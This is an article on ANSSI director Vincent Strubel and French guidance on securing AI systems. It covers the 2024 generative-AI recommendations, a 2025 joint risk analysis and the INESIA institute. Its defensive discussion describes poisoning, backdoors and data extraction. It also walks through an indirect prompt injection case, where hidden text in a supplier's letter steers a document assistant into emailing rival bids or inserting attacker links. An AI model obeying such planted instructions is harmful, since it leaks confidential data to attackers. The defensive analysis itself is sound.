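# Vincent Strubel on the cybersecurity risks of AI systems

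## Who Vincent Strubel is and what ANSSI does

Vincent Strubel is a French engineer and civil servant who has headed ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, since January 2023. ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) defends the computer systems of the state and the country's most critical companies, organises help for victims of cyberattacks, and writes security rules and guidance. The agency published a guide to securing generative AI in April 2024, and in 2025 it became a partner in INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. Strubel holds that AI speeds up known kinds of attack more than it creates a new kind of threat.

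### Career

Strubel studied at the École Polytechnique (class of 2000) and at Télécom ParisTech, now Télécom Paris. In 2005 he joined the DCSSI, the government directorate that became ANSSI in 2009, as a specialist in operating system security. According to the career summary ANSSI (2023) released on his appointment, he ran its laboratory for hardware and software architectures from 2009, its scientific and technical division from 2012 and its expertise department from 2014.

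In July 2020 he moved to the OSIIC, a new body the government formed by merging its transmissions centre with ANSSI's digital department. Martin's *France announces Vincent Strubel as new top cybersecurity official* describes the OSIIC as responsible for protecting classified communications. Strubel therefore spent two and a half years operating sensitive systems instead of advising others on theirs. The Council of Ministers named him director-general of ANSSI on 4 January 2023. His predecessor, Guillaume Poupard, had left the previous month after nine years.

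Strubel still heads ANSSI. He answered questions as its head in June 2026 for Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* (2026), an interview on encryption, regulation and cloud services, and La Lettre's *Cybersécurité : les spécialistes des sondes souveraines montent au créneau* (2026) still identified him as head on 24 August.

The fullest recent statement of his views is the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026), the minutes of his hearing before the lower house's defence committee on 13 May 2026. His answers show an engineer's habits. Asked about data leaks, Strubel talked about obsolete software, two-factor authentication and the thousands of applications that the state runs. He said it was unrealistic to try to fix every software flaw as soon as it appears, and wanted systems designed to tolerate an unfixed flaw for a while.

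### What ANSSI can and cannot do

A decree of 7 July 2009 created ANSSI. It is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), an office of the Prime Minister, so it works across ministries without belonging to any of them. ANSSI's strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, *Au cœur d’un collectif, pour une Nation cyber-résiliente* (2025), lists the agency's five missions: defending critical systems and the victims of attacks, knowing the technology and the threats, sharing that knowledge, supporting the organisations it works with, and regulating.

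ANSSI does not carry out cyberattacks, and it is not an intelligence service. France's offensive cyber capabilities belong to other services. In May, a deputy, Patricia Lemoine, asked Strubel whether France should rethink its restraint, given that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had chosen to develop offensive means. He defended the separation, telling the Assemblée nationale that it keeps roles clear and preserves trust in the agency. He also argued against relying on retaliation, because attackers can rebuild their infrastructure more easily than anyone can repair the damage to a hospital or a water treatment plant.

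A coordination body called the C4 brings ANSSI together with the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the armed forces' cyber command, the defence procurement agency and the foreign ministry. It operates under the authority of the SGDSN. ANSSI does not collect intelligence itself, but the C4 allows it to compare its analysis with that of services that do. Its first-hand knowledge comes largely from the systems it monitors and the incidents it handles.

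Strubel told deputies that the agency's figures carry selection biases and that there is no common unit for counting attacks. For the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games of 2024, ANSSI counted about 500 cyberattacks and the International Olympic Committee counted 55 billion. ANSSI counts an attack only when an attacker has achieved an intended effect on a target. Other methods count every message an attacker sends, and a single attempt to flood a server can involve billions. A steady count of incidents at ANSSI can therefore indicate something about the successful attacks that reach the agency, but very little about how many attempts failed or what tools, including AI, attackers used.

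ANSSI counted about 1,360 incidents a year in both 2024 and 2025. It receives about ten reports a day, of which roughly four prove to be real incidents that need deeper work. The largest operation took 2,500 person-days, the equivalent of twenty people working full time for six months.

ANSSI has about 660 staff, fewer than some of its European counterparts, and can carry out about 50 security audits a year. France has about 300 operators of vital importance, the public and private bodies whose failure would endanger the country, and many of them run several systems. Auditing each operator once would take six years and leave no audits for the ministries. So Strubel puts the most critical systems first, including those of nuclear power stations, and leaves much of the rest to private auditors whom the agency has vetted under a scheme that dates from 2014.

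In April 2026, attackers broke into a portal of the ANTS, the agency that handles French identity documents, and took personal data. According to Lemoine, a security expert said he had warned the ANTS of two critical flaws well before the attack, and one of them was still open a week after it. Strubel replied that ANSSI had audited the system that holds biometric data, and that the portal was not the most critical of the agency's systems. He said that finding flaws is less of a problem than getting them fixed. His reply fairly describes how an agency with 50 audits a year has to choose what to audit. It also supports the deputy's point, since ANSSI can recommend a repair and still depend on somebody else to make it.

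ANSSI still received some of the blame. On 30 April the Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a national authority for digital affairs and AI, which some commentators took as a rebuke to ANSSI. Strubel denied any tension with the Prime Minister, saying that if there were any, the agency would soon have a new director-general. He said the reform concerns how the state manages its computing, while ANSSI will continue to set security requirements and check that they are met. *Cybersécurité de l’État* (2026), an opinion piece in INCYBER NEWS, defended the agency and argued for holding decision-makers responsible.

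Events since then fit Strubel's reading better than the idea of a demotion. In September, Belfiore reported in *REACTIV* (2026) that Lecornu had asked ANSSI to set up REACTIV, a reinforced capacity to respond to attacks and leaks in the administration. The same day, Marchive reported in *Une véritable autorité de l’Anssi en cas de cyberattaque* (2026) that the agency would gain more authority when attackers hit a ministry. But on 1 October, Rahmoune described in *Personne n'est à l'abri !* (2026) a data leak at ANSSI itself and at the state's digital directorate, through a flaw in the data analysis software Metabase.

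### What NIS 2 would add

NIS 2 is a European Union directive that obliges organisations in 18 sectors to protect their networks and information systems. Each member state must write it into national law. This would be ANSSI's largest change of scale since its creation, because the agency would supervise organisations far beyond the state and the vital operators.

Counts of those organisations differ. Strubel spoke in May of about 20,000 regulated entities. RTL's *15.000 entreprises concernées, débats sur le chiffrement* (2026) reported more than 18,000 in November. *Cybersécurité* (2026), from the parliamentary television channel LCP, put the total at 15,000 to 18,000, at least thirty times today's 500.

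The bill would also change enforcement powers. Today, if an operator breaks the rules, ANSSI can take the matter to a judge, who may impose criminal penalties. Under the bill, an independent commission could impose administrative sanctions, which Strubel expects to be faster and more effective. According to *Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the text that went to the vote, ANSSI could also make the victim of an attack warn its customers, or announce the incident in the victim's place.

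Because ANSSI both helps organisations and punishes them, a company that fears a penalty may hesitate to call for help. ANSSI acknowledges this problem in its strategic plan and commits to organising its inspections so that decisions are impartial and the organisations it assists still trust it. This approach has not yet been tested in practice.

France had until 17 October 2024 to transpose the directive, but the government presented its bill only two days before the deadline. The upper house adopted it at first reading on 12 March 2025 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la résilience des infrastructures critiques*, 2025). Senators had added an article guaranteeing the inviolability of encrypted messaging, against the government's advice. The dispute over that article held up the bill for months, until deputies removed the article on 10 November 2026 (LCP, *Loi sur la cybersécurité*, 2026).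 A week later the Assemblée nationale passed the bill by 464 votes to 64.

The bill is not yet law because deputies and senators still have to agree on a common version, and France faces a case before the EU's Court of Justice over the delay. Once the bill passes, organisations will have time to adapt. *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (Musset, 2026) gives the end of 2028 as the target for compliance. ANSSI therefore faced the events of 2026 with its old powers, and most of the organisations that NIS 2 covers had no new duties.

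The bill also exposed a disagreement between Strubel and part of the French security industry. Operators of vital importance must currently use security products that ANSSI has approved, and French makers of detection sensors want to keep that obligation. La Lettre reported in August that Strubel appears to favour a change that would reopen the market to American products. At the May hearing, he had warned against systematically excluding certain suppliers and against the illusion of digital self-sufficiency.

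Staffing may be the tighter limit. With 660 people and 20,000 entities, ANSSI would have about thirty entities per employee, even counting staff who do other work. The agency plans automated audits, an online portal and more work through intermediaries. La Lettre's *Les nouvelles courroies de transmission cyber dans l'industrie à l'initiative de l'Anssi* (2026) reports that four new incident response centres are meant to help secure subcontractors in the car industry, chemicals, renewable energy and alternative telecoms. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reports that new posts in the state's cyber services were being added slowly in early December.

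### Three questions about AI

Discussion of AI and cybersecurity often runs together three questions that call for different evidence:

- How far does AI help attackers? Here AI is a tool, for instance for finding software flaws or writing malicious code. Cryptography comes in as well, and ANSSI has published an opinion on what AI's advances in mathematics mean for it.
- How can someone attack an AI system? Here AI is the target, and the concern is a company or ministry that has installed a model and connected it to its data.
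- How far does AI help defenders? Here AI is again a tool, this time for detecting intrusions or analysing them.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If criminals turned out to gain little from AI, a hospital's badly protected AI assistant would be no safer. ANSSI's role also varies. It studies attackers, advises the owners of AI systems, and has committed to helping the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act assess high-risk systems, though it is not the main enforcer of that law.

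ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* formally defines cybersecurity for AI systems as targets of attack. It describes an AI system as a set of hardware and software in which at least one component runs a model learned from data. The cybersecurity of such a system is the study of its vulnerabilities and of the measures that remedy them, so as to guarantee three properties against an attacker: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data or the model), integrity (nobody can tamper with them) and availability (the system works when its users need it). ANSSI deliberately bases this definition on an analogy with ordinary software.

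The vulnerabilities can lie in a single component, in the way the components fit together, or in the system's links to a wider network. Learning from data also creates vulnerabilities that ordinary software lacks. ANSSI treats training as part of the supply chain, meaning the outside models, data, software and services on which a system is built. An attacker who corrupts the training data, a technique called data poisoning, corrupts the model and every system that runs it. An attacker may also use access to a finished model to recover confidential data from its training.

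The definition excludes errors that nobody deliberately caused. ANSSI classes false answers, "hallucinations" and poor performance as safety issues, where "safety" means reliable operation when there is no attacker.

One of the agency's own cases, an AI assistant that writes code for a company's programmers, shows the difference. If the assistant produces a login page with a security flaw, the flaw is an accuracy problem if the model made a mistake, but a cybersecurity problem if someone poisoned the training data to cause it, even though the code is the same. Whether the developer was entitled to train the model on people's personal data is a privacy question, which falls under ANSSI's definition only where an attacker could get at the data. Whether the company should replace its junior programmers with the assistant is an ethical question, which falls outside the definition.

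Accuracy and security overlap because an attacker may later find and exploit an accidental flaw, and ANSSI deals with errors that create this risk. But if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little human input, deleted a company's files by mistake, the loss would count as a safety failure rather than a security failure, however large it was.

The boundary shifts again when the AI system is itself a security product. An intrusion detector that misses an attack has failed at accuracy, and its purpose is to detect attacks accurately. ANSSI puts such cases in a separate line of work, which it calls cybersecurity by AI.

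## The first security guidance for AI, 2023 to 2024

ANSSI co-signed an international guide before publishing its own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, led the publication of the "Guidelines for Secure AI System Development" in November 2023. More than 20 organisations took part, according to ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025).

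The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life. During design, developers should work out how someone might attack the system and consider security when choosing a model. During development, they should check their suppliers and document their data and models. At deployment, they should protect the model and the machines it runs on, and have a plan for incidents. Once the system is running, its owners should monitor it, manage updates and share what they learn.

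### What the 2024 guide covers

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), published on 29 April 2024, is much more technical. It gives 35 recommendations for companies and public bodies that use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text or code in reply to a request. The guide covers four uses: summarising documents, retrieving information from them, chatbots, and writing source code. It leaves out data quality, model performance, ethics, intellectual property and personal data, much as ANSSI's definition of AI cybersecurity does. The recommendations are not binding unless a regulation makes them compulsory, according to the French original, ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024).

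ANSSI treats a generative AI system first of all as a standard business application that needs the same basic security as any other. This is close to Strubel's view that AI mostly speeds up known kinds of attack. About half of its recommendations, such as those on administrator accounts, secure hosting and a fallback procedure for system failures, would suit any sensitive application. The rest deal with weaknesses specific to models that learn from data.

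The guide divides the life of a system into training, deployment and production, when staff use it. These phases repeat whenever the organisation retrains the model. Different parties can also control different phases, for instance when a company trains a model in a public cloud and runs it on its own servers. ANSSI therefore wants a risk analysis before training starts to settle who is responsible for what.

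Borrowing from a classification by the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ANSSI distinguishes three classes of attack:

- **Manipulation:** the attacker sends malicious queries to a system in production. The system may then give unexpected answers, take dangerous actions or stop working.
- **Infection:** the attacker corrupts the system during training, through data poisoning or by inserting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular query can trigger later.
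- **Exfiltration:** the attacker steals information from a system in production, such as its training data, other users' queries or the model's parameters.

An attacker who steals a model's parameters can use them to design better malicious queries. In several of ANSSI's examples, the attacker instead goes through something connected to the model. An attacker who controls a plugin, an add-on that links the system to another application, could insert malicious code into an email that the system writes. One who controls a web page that the system consults could manipulate the model without sending it a query.

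Seventeen of the recommendations apply to every phase, four to training, three to deployment and five to production. The last six cover special cases: three are about AI-written code, one is about services open to the public, and two are about tools that an outside company runs.

### The main recommendations

ANSSI's strictest rule is a recommendation to configure an AI system so that it cannot carry out critical actions automatically. These include bank transactions, publishing content, anything with a physical effect on people, and changes to the network such as creating privileged accounts. A person has to approve such actions because most LLMs can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes invent things.

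Under a second rule, which also covers less serious actions, organisations should limit or even prohibit automated actions when the system handles material they do not control, such as emails or web pages. The rule guards against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

Access to data is harder to control in an AI system than in ordinary software. A document server can block access to a file for anyone without the right permission, but nobody can attach access rights to what a trained neural network learned from a particular file. The network may also reproduce passages close to its training data, which ANSSI calls "regurgitation". ANSSI therefore tells organisations to assume that anyone who can use a model might recover its training data, and to train it only on data that all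 its users are entitled to see. More sensitive documents belong in a separate database, where permissions still work. Organisations must reconsider who is entitled to see the training data each time they retrain the model, especially if they reuse what staff typed into the system.

ANSSI also wants training, deployment and production to take place in separate environments, each with its own network, servers, storage and accounts. Different people work in each one, and separation makes it harder for an intruder to move from a test machine to the live system. ANSSI advises against models that keep learning from their users in production, since an attacker could poison such a model by using it.

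This separation has proved expensive. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) turns the 35 recommendations into practical steps. The working group at Campus Cyber, a hub near Paris for the French cybersecurity industry, included staff from BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault and Airbus. According to Hub France IA's *AI Security*, the group wanted to find what confused experts new to AI, what would be hard to apply and what was missing. All the contributors had trouble obtaining GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and could not afford to give each environment its own. They also struggled to separate storage physically.

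Campus Cyber suggests cheaper substitutes, including separation by software, rented GPU time in the cloud, and differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a dataset to protect the individual records in it. Differential privacy does not stop an intruder from moving between environments. If companies of this size cannot afford full separation, a hospital or a town council is unlikely to manage it.

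AI-written code may contain accidental or planted flaws, so ANSSI wants developers to check all of it, make sure any software libraries it refers to are harmless, and prevent it from running or entering the company's code base automatically. ANSSI strongly advises against using AI to write whole functions for encryption, access rights or the processing of sensitive data. Campus Cyber adds that companies using AI to review code should use a different model from the one that wrote it. It also proposes withholding AI coding licences from developers on critical projects.

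The firmest advice for ordinary staff is never to put sensitive data into public services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepL. The employer does not control these services, and ANSSI notes that most providers use what people send them to improve their models. Campus Cyber suggests blocking such tools and offering a similar one in-house. Without a usable alternative, staff will be tempted to get round the block.

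### An assistant that reads internal documents

Suppose a ministry builds such an in-house assistant. It downloads an open model, runs it on its own servers, and loads contracts, personnel files and incoming letters into a database. When an employee asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in the database, adds them to the question and sends both to the model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also write emails and send them through a plugin.

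The table applies ANSSI's recommendations, with their numbers, to this case.

| Attack | Measures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gets the assistant to reveal a colleague's salary (exfiltration) | Keep personnel files out of training, and retrieve only documents that this employee may open (R8, R18) | If the ministry has set permissions too loosely, the assistant will find the file much faster than a person would |
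| The downloaded model contains a backdoor (infection) | Use a file format that cannot run hidden code, and audit the system before launch (R6, R23) | The auditors may never try the query that triggers the backdoor |
| An intruder alters the model's files (infection) | Separate the environments and check regularly that the files have not changed (R12, R20) | An administrator with legitimate access could still make the change and disable the check |
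| A supplier's letter contains hidden instructions (manipulation) | Filter answers, and require a person to approve emails (R25, R27) | The filter may miss the leak, and the person may approve without reading |
| An intruder takes over the assistant's server and tries to reach the payroll system | Isolate the assistant, and filter and authenticate its connections (R26, R28) | The links to documents and email must stay open for the assistant to work |

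The supplier's letter is the hardest of these to deal with. Suppose it contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find rival bidders' prices and email them to an outside address. A purchasing officer asks the assistant to summarise the bids, and the software retrieves the letter along with the others. Access rights do not help, because the officer is entitled to see every bid. The input filters that ANSSI describes check users' queries, and the officer's query is harmless. An output filter will catch the prices only if the ministry has marked them as sensitive. If the filter misses them, the officer must notice the strange address before approving the email.

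The attacker may not need the email. The hidden text could tell the model to include in its summary a link to a site the attacker controls. ANSSI warns about malicious links in answers, but approval of actions does not cover them, since the assistant has only written text. Campus Cyber partly addresses this by advising organisations to check outside data for instructions meant to divert the model, though such a check can miss unfamiliar wording. The ministry could go further and process each supplier's letter separately from rival bids, but then the assistant could not compare them.

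If the attack succeeds, good records will help investigators trace it. ANSSI recommends logging the user's query, the text that reached the model, every use of a plugin and the final answer (R29). If only the officer's query were logged, investigators couldn't tell that the attack came from the letter. The logs will contain confidential material, so the ministry has to protect them as well.

ANSSI later published a separate guide for this kind of system, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on 17 November 2026. It covers how these systems access, select and use outside information. In presenting the guide, ANSSI notes that some of the published attacks on their components are already in use.

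### AI agents

The 2024 guide's main limitation is that it does not cover agents, as Campus Cyber points out in its preamble. The ministry's assistant answers one question at a time, whereas an agent would take a goal, such as renewing a contract, and choose its own steps and tools.

Many of the recommendations still apply to agents, which need isolation, detailed logs and as few access rights as possible. Their owners should review those rights regularly. The limits on automatic action matter even more for agents than for chatbots, but they are much harder to follow. An agent that waits for approval at every important step saves its user little time, and one that reads email or browses the web handles uncontrolled material almost constantly. An organisation that applied the 2024 guide strictly would have to restrict its agents to minor tasks.

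In May 2026, other cybersecurity agencies similarly advised organisations to use agents ideally only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. They also warned of privilege escalation, where an agent gains more rights than its owner intended, and of gaps in accountability.

The 2024 guide does not settle whose rights an agent should have. Campus Cyber recommends treating generative AI systems as privileged users. It proposes giving the system its own restricted account, passing on the user's rights, or combining the two. When one AI system calls another, the user's access token should be passed along with the request and determine what both systems may do. This prevents a junior employee from using an agent to reach the director's files. It gives less protection when the director is the user, because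 a prompt injection would then have the director's access.

The guide also has little on sequences of actions. ANSSI's rule depends on identifying critical actions in advance, but an agent can cause harm through steps that look harmless on their own. For example, its job may include both reading confidential files and posting messages on a supplier's website. Doing one after the other can leak a file's contents, and a person who approves each step separately could miss it.

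ANSSI took two and a half years to publish guidance specifically on agents. In August 2025 it released design principles for LLM systems based on "zero trust", an approach in which no user or component is trusted by default. In February 2026, ANSSI's incident response team, CERT-FR (2026), still referred readers to the 2024 guide in its report on generative AI threats. The same month, Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026) placed agentic systems in a chapter on "other techniques to follow". In June, ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page listed no publications with titles about agents.

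ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* on 30 October 2026. It belongs to the agency's Essentiels series, short summaries of good practice that direct readers to longer guides. French organisations that deployed agents before that date used rules that ANSSI had written mainly for chatbots, document search and coding assistants.

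## The Paris AI Action Summit and the founding of INESIA, 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025, and ANSSI used it to seek international support for its approach to AI security. On 7 February, ANSSI published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, a joint risk analysis that 19 agencies from 18 other countries co-signed. Five French institutions also co-signed it: the CNIL; Inria, the national computer science research institute; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation; and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency.

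### The joint risk analysis

The document has four pages of analysis and advice, followed by a three-page checklist. It deals with AI systems as targets. The signatories also briefly address attackers who use AI, saying that it already amplifies known techniques by lowering the skill they require and allowing larger attacks.

The signatories begin with the computing capacity, models, software libraries and data that an AI system depends on. Different companies may supply these, and some protect themselves much better than others. The signatories then sort AI-specific attacks into three classes, describe five risk scenarios and recommend measures. They do not score the scenarios for likelihood or damage. Each organisation has to carry out its own risk analysis for the system it wants to deploy.

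The three classes are poisoning, extraction and evasion, which correspond roughly to infection, exfiltration and manipulation in the 2024 guide. A press release, ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), gives an example of each:

- Poisoning: an attacker tampers with the AI behind a warehouse's security cameras, so that it treats anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless and does not raise the alarm.
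- Extraction: a spy recovers a vaccine formula from a pharmaceutical company's AI system.
- Evasion: a fraudster alters the details of a bank transfer so that the fraud detector lets it through. The detector itself is intact.

The five scenarios are broader, and several involve no AI-specific attack at all:

- An intruder uses an ordinary technical or human weakness to break into the servers that host the AI system.
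- An attacker gets in through a supplier, for instance by corrupting an open-source library that the system uses.
- An attack spreads through the links between the AI system and other systems. Indirect prompt injection belongs here, and the danger is greatest when the AI system is connected to industrial machinery.
- Staff rely too much on automation and miss strange behaviour, or use public AI tools without permission ("shadow AI"). In the long run, the organisation may no longer be able to do the work without AI.
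- An attacker corrupts a training database, and the finished system gives wrong answers.

ANSSI said in its press release that conventional attacks, such as hijacking a user's account or exploiting a flaw in a software component, remained the most credible threat to AI systems. It expected AI-specific attacks to be less credible in the near future and described the warehouse attack as particularly complex. This ranking applies Strubel's general position to AI as a target. ANSSI published no incident counts to support the ranking, and its November 2026 warning about attacks on retrieval-augmented systems shows that part of the ranking is out of date.

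According to the press release, AI systems are also harder to investigate than ordinary software. When one behaves oddly, investigators may be unable to find out why, so they cannot quickly tell an attack from an error. ANSSI therefore wants organisations to design their systems so that they can manage for a long time without the AI component, or with one they no longer trust.

### Advice to users, developers and policymakers

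The signatories advise organisations to match a system's autonomy to the risk, business needs and the importance of its actions. A water company, for example, might use the same model to summarise maintenance reports and to adjust the chlorine dose at a treatment plant. The model can write the summaries unaided because an engineer reads them. A wrong dose could harm people, so an operator should approve any significant change, and the plant must be able to run without the model.

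In its 2024 guide, ANSSI told organisations to prevent generative AI from carrying out critical actions automatically. The joint checklist is slightly looser, with advice only to "limit" such automation. This leaves room for industrial systems that have to react faster than a person can, but each organisation has to decide how much automation is too much.

The signatories also want organisations to map their AI supply chain. The water company would list its model, software libraries, hardware and datasets, including where the data came from and how it was processed. If a flaw appeared in a library, the company would know which systems were exposed. Mapping the data would also help it judge the risk of poisoning and what an attacker could extract. But a customer can only map what its suppliers disclose, and the developer of a commercial model may not reveal its training data.

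Organisations should also track every connection between the AI system and the rest of their network, and keep only those the task requires. The checklist includes some questions that a purchasing department could ask as easily as a security team, such as whether the supplier is financially sound, whether the contract lets the customer take its data back, and whether the customer could do so in time.

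The signatories recommend that policymakers fund research on attacks against AI, on computing methods that protect privacy, and on new offensive uses of AI. They want governments to build the capacity to evaluate and certify the security of AI products against shared standards. They also call for more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, with a clear division of responsibilities.

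### Who signed, and what the text can achieve

The joint analysis builds on the November 2023 Guidelines. It is much less technical than the 2024 guide, which concerns generative AI, but it also covers other systems such as cameras and fraud detectors, along with organisational failures and advice to governments.

Twelve other EU members, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, signed through their agencies. Canada, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom also signed. The United States, China, Japan, Australia and Spain did not. The American absence is notable because CISA had jointly led the 2023 Guidelines. The absence of the United States and China also limits the text's reach, since the companies that build the most capable models are mainly American and Chinese.

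The analysis has no legal force, so it cannot require a developer to reveal where its data came from or a hospital to separate its AI system from its other networks. Its disclaimer describes it as "only intended to contribute to discussions", and the signatories accept no liability for its use. It can give buyers questions to put into a contract, and it gives agencies in 19 countries, including France, a common vocabulary for incidents.

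ANSSI has tried to keep the discussion going. On 12 February 2025 it brought together the heads of national cybersecurity agencies, and in November it took over the chair of the G7's cyber working group, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). Any binding requirements will come from elsewhere, chiefly the EU's AI Act. The agency has followed the European standards bodies as they define what the Act's cybersecurity rules will require of high-risk systems.

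### The crisis exercise at Campus Cyber

ANSSI used the joint analysis as the basis for a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber on 11 February. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a review ANSSI published that September, reports that 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, plus 50 facilitators and observers. They came from more than 70 organisations, from start-ups to technology giants. ANSSI had concluded that AI specialists and cybersecurity specialists did not work together enough, so it mixed them in each crisis room. One expert in crisis management and one in AI security led each discussion.

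The exercise took place on paper, and the organisers revealed the story in stages. In the first part, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical vulnerability in an open-source model specialised in office work, and data leaked through an AI office assistant. In the second, a state attacker poisoned video surveillance data at an airport to compromise a critical AI control system. At each stage, participants had to decide what to do, whom to tell and how to find out what the attacker had reached.

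The airport scenario closely resembles the warehouse attack that ANSSI described the next day as particularly complex. It was still a reasonable choice for an exercise, because a poisoned model raises questions that neither security teams nor data scientists can answer alone. A security team may know how to isolate a server but not how to tell whether a model's behaviour has changed, while a data scientist may be able to measure the change without recognising it as an attack.

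Participants agreed that ordinary security comes first, and identified eight further issues, including the supply chain, the sharing of information about flaws in models, and the division of responsibility between suppliers and customers. Their recommendations cover governance, protection, defence and resilience. Many repeat standard advice about access rights or training, but several are specific to AI:

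- A flawed model is hard to patch because retraining it is expensive. Organisations should be ready to replace it temporarily or adjust selected parameters.
- Public security alerts should be written so that data scientists can use them, since they are often the people who deploy the models.
- Teams should watch for gradual changes, such as a rising rate of false alarms, as well as for obvious failures.
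- Continuity plans should include manual procedures for critical work that AI normally does.
- Systems should record a model's intermediate reasoning, so that investigators can study it after an incident.

The last recommendation is weaker than it looks, because the reasoning that a model writes out does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Investigators would need other evidence as well. An annex to the exercise, also from ANSSI, suggests that this might include a full map of the system's components, data flows, access rights and past results, with continuous monitoring for anomalies.

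The exercise could not show whether any of these measures work, because nobody attacked a real system. ANSSI presents the recommendations as a summary of the discussions that does not bind the participants or the organisers. It also released the scenario, the questions and the facilitators' notes in English, so other organisations can repeat the exercise with their own systems in mind.

### Strubel on trust

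In ANSSI's press release of 12 February, Strubel said the summit had shown that AI and cybersecurity experts need to work together better. Their dialogue, he said, should allow a more objective view of the risks and opportunities, far from "the merchants of fear and the merchants of dreams". He saw this as the only way for people to deploy AI they can trust, with security considered from the design stage.

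In Strubel's view, trust in an AI system should depend on evidence about that system, as it does for other software. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires methods that produce comparable results and people who can test AI systems. In early 2025, several French public bodies had some of the necessary skills, but there was no single place where they worked together.

### INESIA: four partners and no new legal body

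Clara Chappaz, then the minister responsible for AI, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, a week before ANSSI published the joint analysis. LNE (2025) says the institute is meant to ensure national security in the field of AI and to build the public trust on which wide adoption depends. The government repeated the argument about trust that spring in *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), which calls the institute a first in Europe. The United Kingdom already had an AI safety institute, so the claim is true only if Europe excludes the United Kingdom. Through INESIA, France became a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which also includes the United States, Japan, Canada, Kenya and others.

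The government created INESIA by asking four existing bodies (ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN) to work together, without setting up a separate legal entity. Two parts of the state steer them: the SGDSN, to which ANSSI belongs, and the Directorate General for Enterprises (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business.

According to ANSSI's annual report, INESIA's work has three strands: support for AI regulation, systemic risks, and the performance and reliability of AI. Among the partners, Inria provides academic research. LNE has worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. PEReN advises the authorities that regulate digital services. Under France's plan for the AI Act, those authorities will consult it on the performance and robustness of AI systems.

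ANSSI contributes researchers and engineers who know how attackers work. It has studied AI since 2017, at first mainly as a way to detect intrusions, and widened its work in 2022 to cover the security of AI systems themselves. Because ANSSI's definition of cybersecurity requires an attacker, a model that gives dangerous advice without anyone manipulating it falls within INESIA's remit but mostly outside ANSSI's. The other three partners therefore have to cover much of what other countries' AI safety institutes study.

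Responsibility for enforcing the AI Act is similarly divided among several bodies. In September 2025 the government chose to rely on the authorities that already supervise each sector, with the DGE and the consumer protection directorate coordinating them. ANSSI will advise the sector authorities on cybersecurity. INESIA can help them understand a model, but none of its three strands of work gives it the power to keep one off the market.

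### How ANSSI evaluates AI products

ANSSI also has to judge AI products in its own right. It already issues "security visas" to show buyers which security products they can trust. In 2025 it issued 499, of which 130 were certifications and 369 were qualifications. Specialist laboratories approved by the agency evaluate the products. The methods for evaluating AI systems are still under development. ANSSI reports that it worked on them in 2025 with French and foreign partners, and it lists helping to build certification schemes among its priorities for AI.

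This is difficult partly because a test result depends heavily on what the attacker can do. In ANSSI's definition of AI cybersecurity, attackers range from those who can only send queries through an interface to those with full access down to the hardware. They may know little about the model or everything, and may be able to read or alter some of its training data. A chatbot that withstands a month of hostile questions could fail quickly against someone who has its parameters. A certificate would have to state which of these attackers the evaluators considered. It would also need a rule for retraining, since a retrained model may behave differently from the one they tested.

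Evaluators also have to look for accidental errors that an intruder could exploit. In one of ANSSI's examples, an AI system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules may write a rule that is too permissive. In another, a system that labels documents by sensitivity may leave a confidential file unprotected.

In June 2025, ANSSI joined the CNIL, PEReN and a national cybersecurity research programme in launching PANAME, a project to build an open-source library for auditing the privacy of AI models. The partners planned to release the library during 2026. ANSSI also supported the deployment of Albert, a generative AI tool that the state's digital directorate developed for the administration. In July 2025, it studied the market for AI in intrusion detection and incident response.

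La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (25 August 2026) reported that ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products and systems that contain AI. The agency had issued a call for tenders, linked to a working group called Sepia, for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations. Asking outsiders to find faults in a method before relying on it is good practice, but the tender also suggests that ANSSI's approach was still unsettled 18 months after the joint analysis had urged governments to develop the capacity for such evaluations.

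### INESIA's means and its task

INESIA's design allowed it to start with experienced staff and laboratories without the state having to set up another agency, but its partners have other work to do. ANSSI's 2025 budget of €44.2 million, excluding salaries, also had to pay for incident response, audits and preparations for NIS 2. An ANSSI engineer who tests a new model for INESIA is unavailable for those tasks, and ANSSI could easily call them back if there were a major cyberattack.

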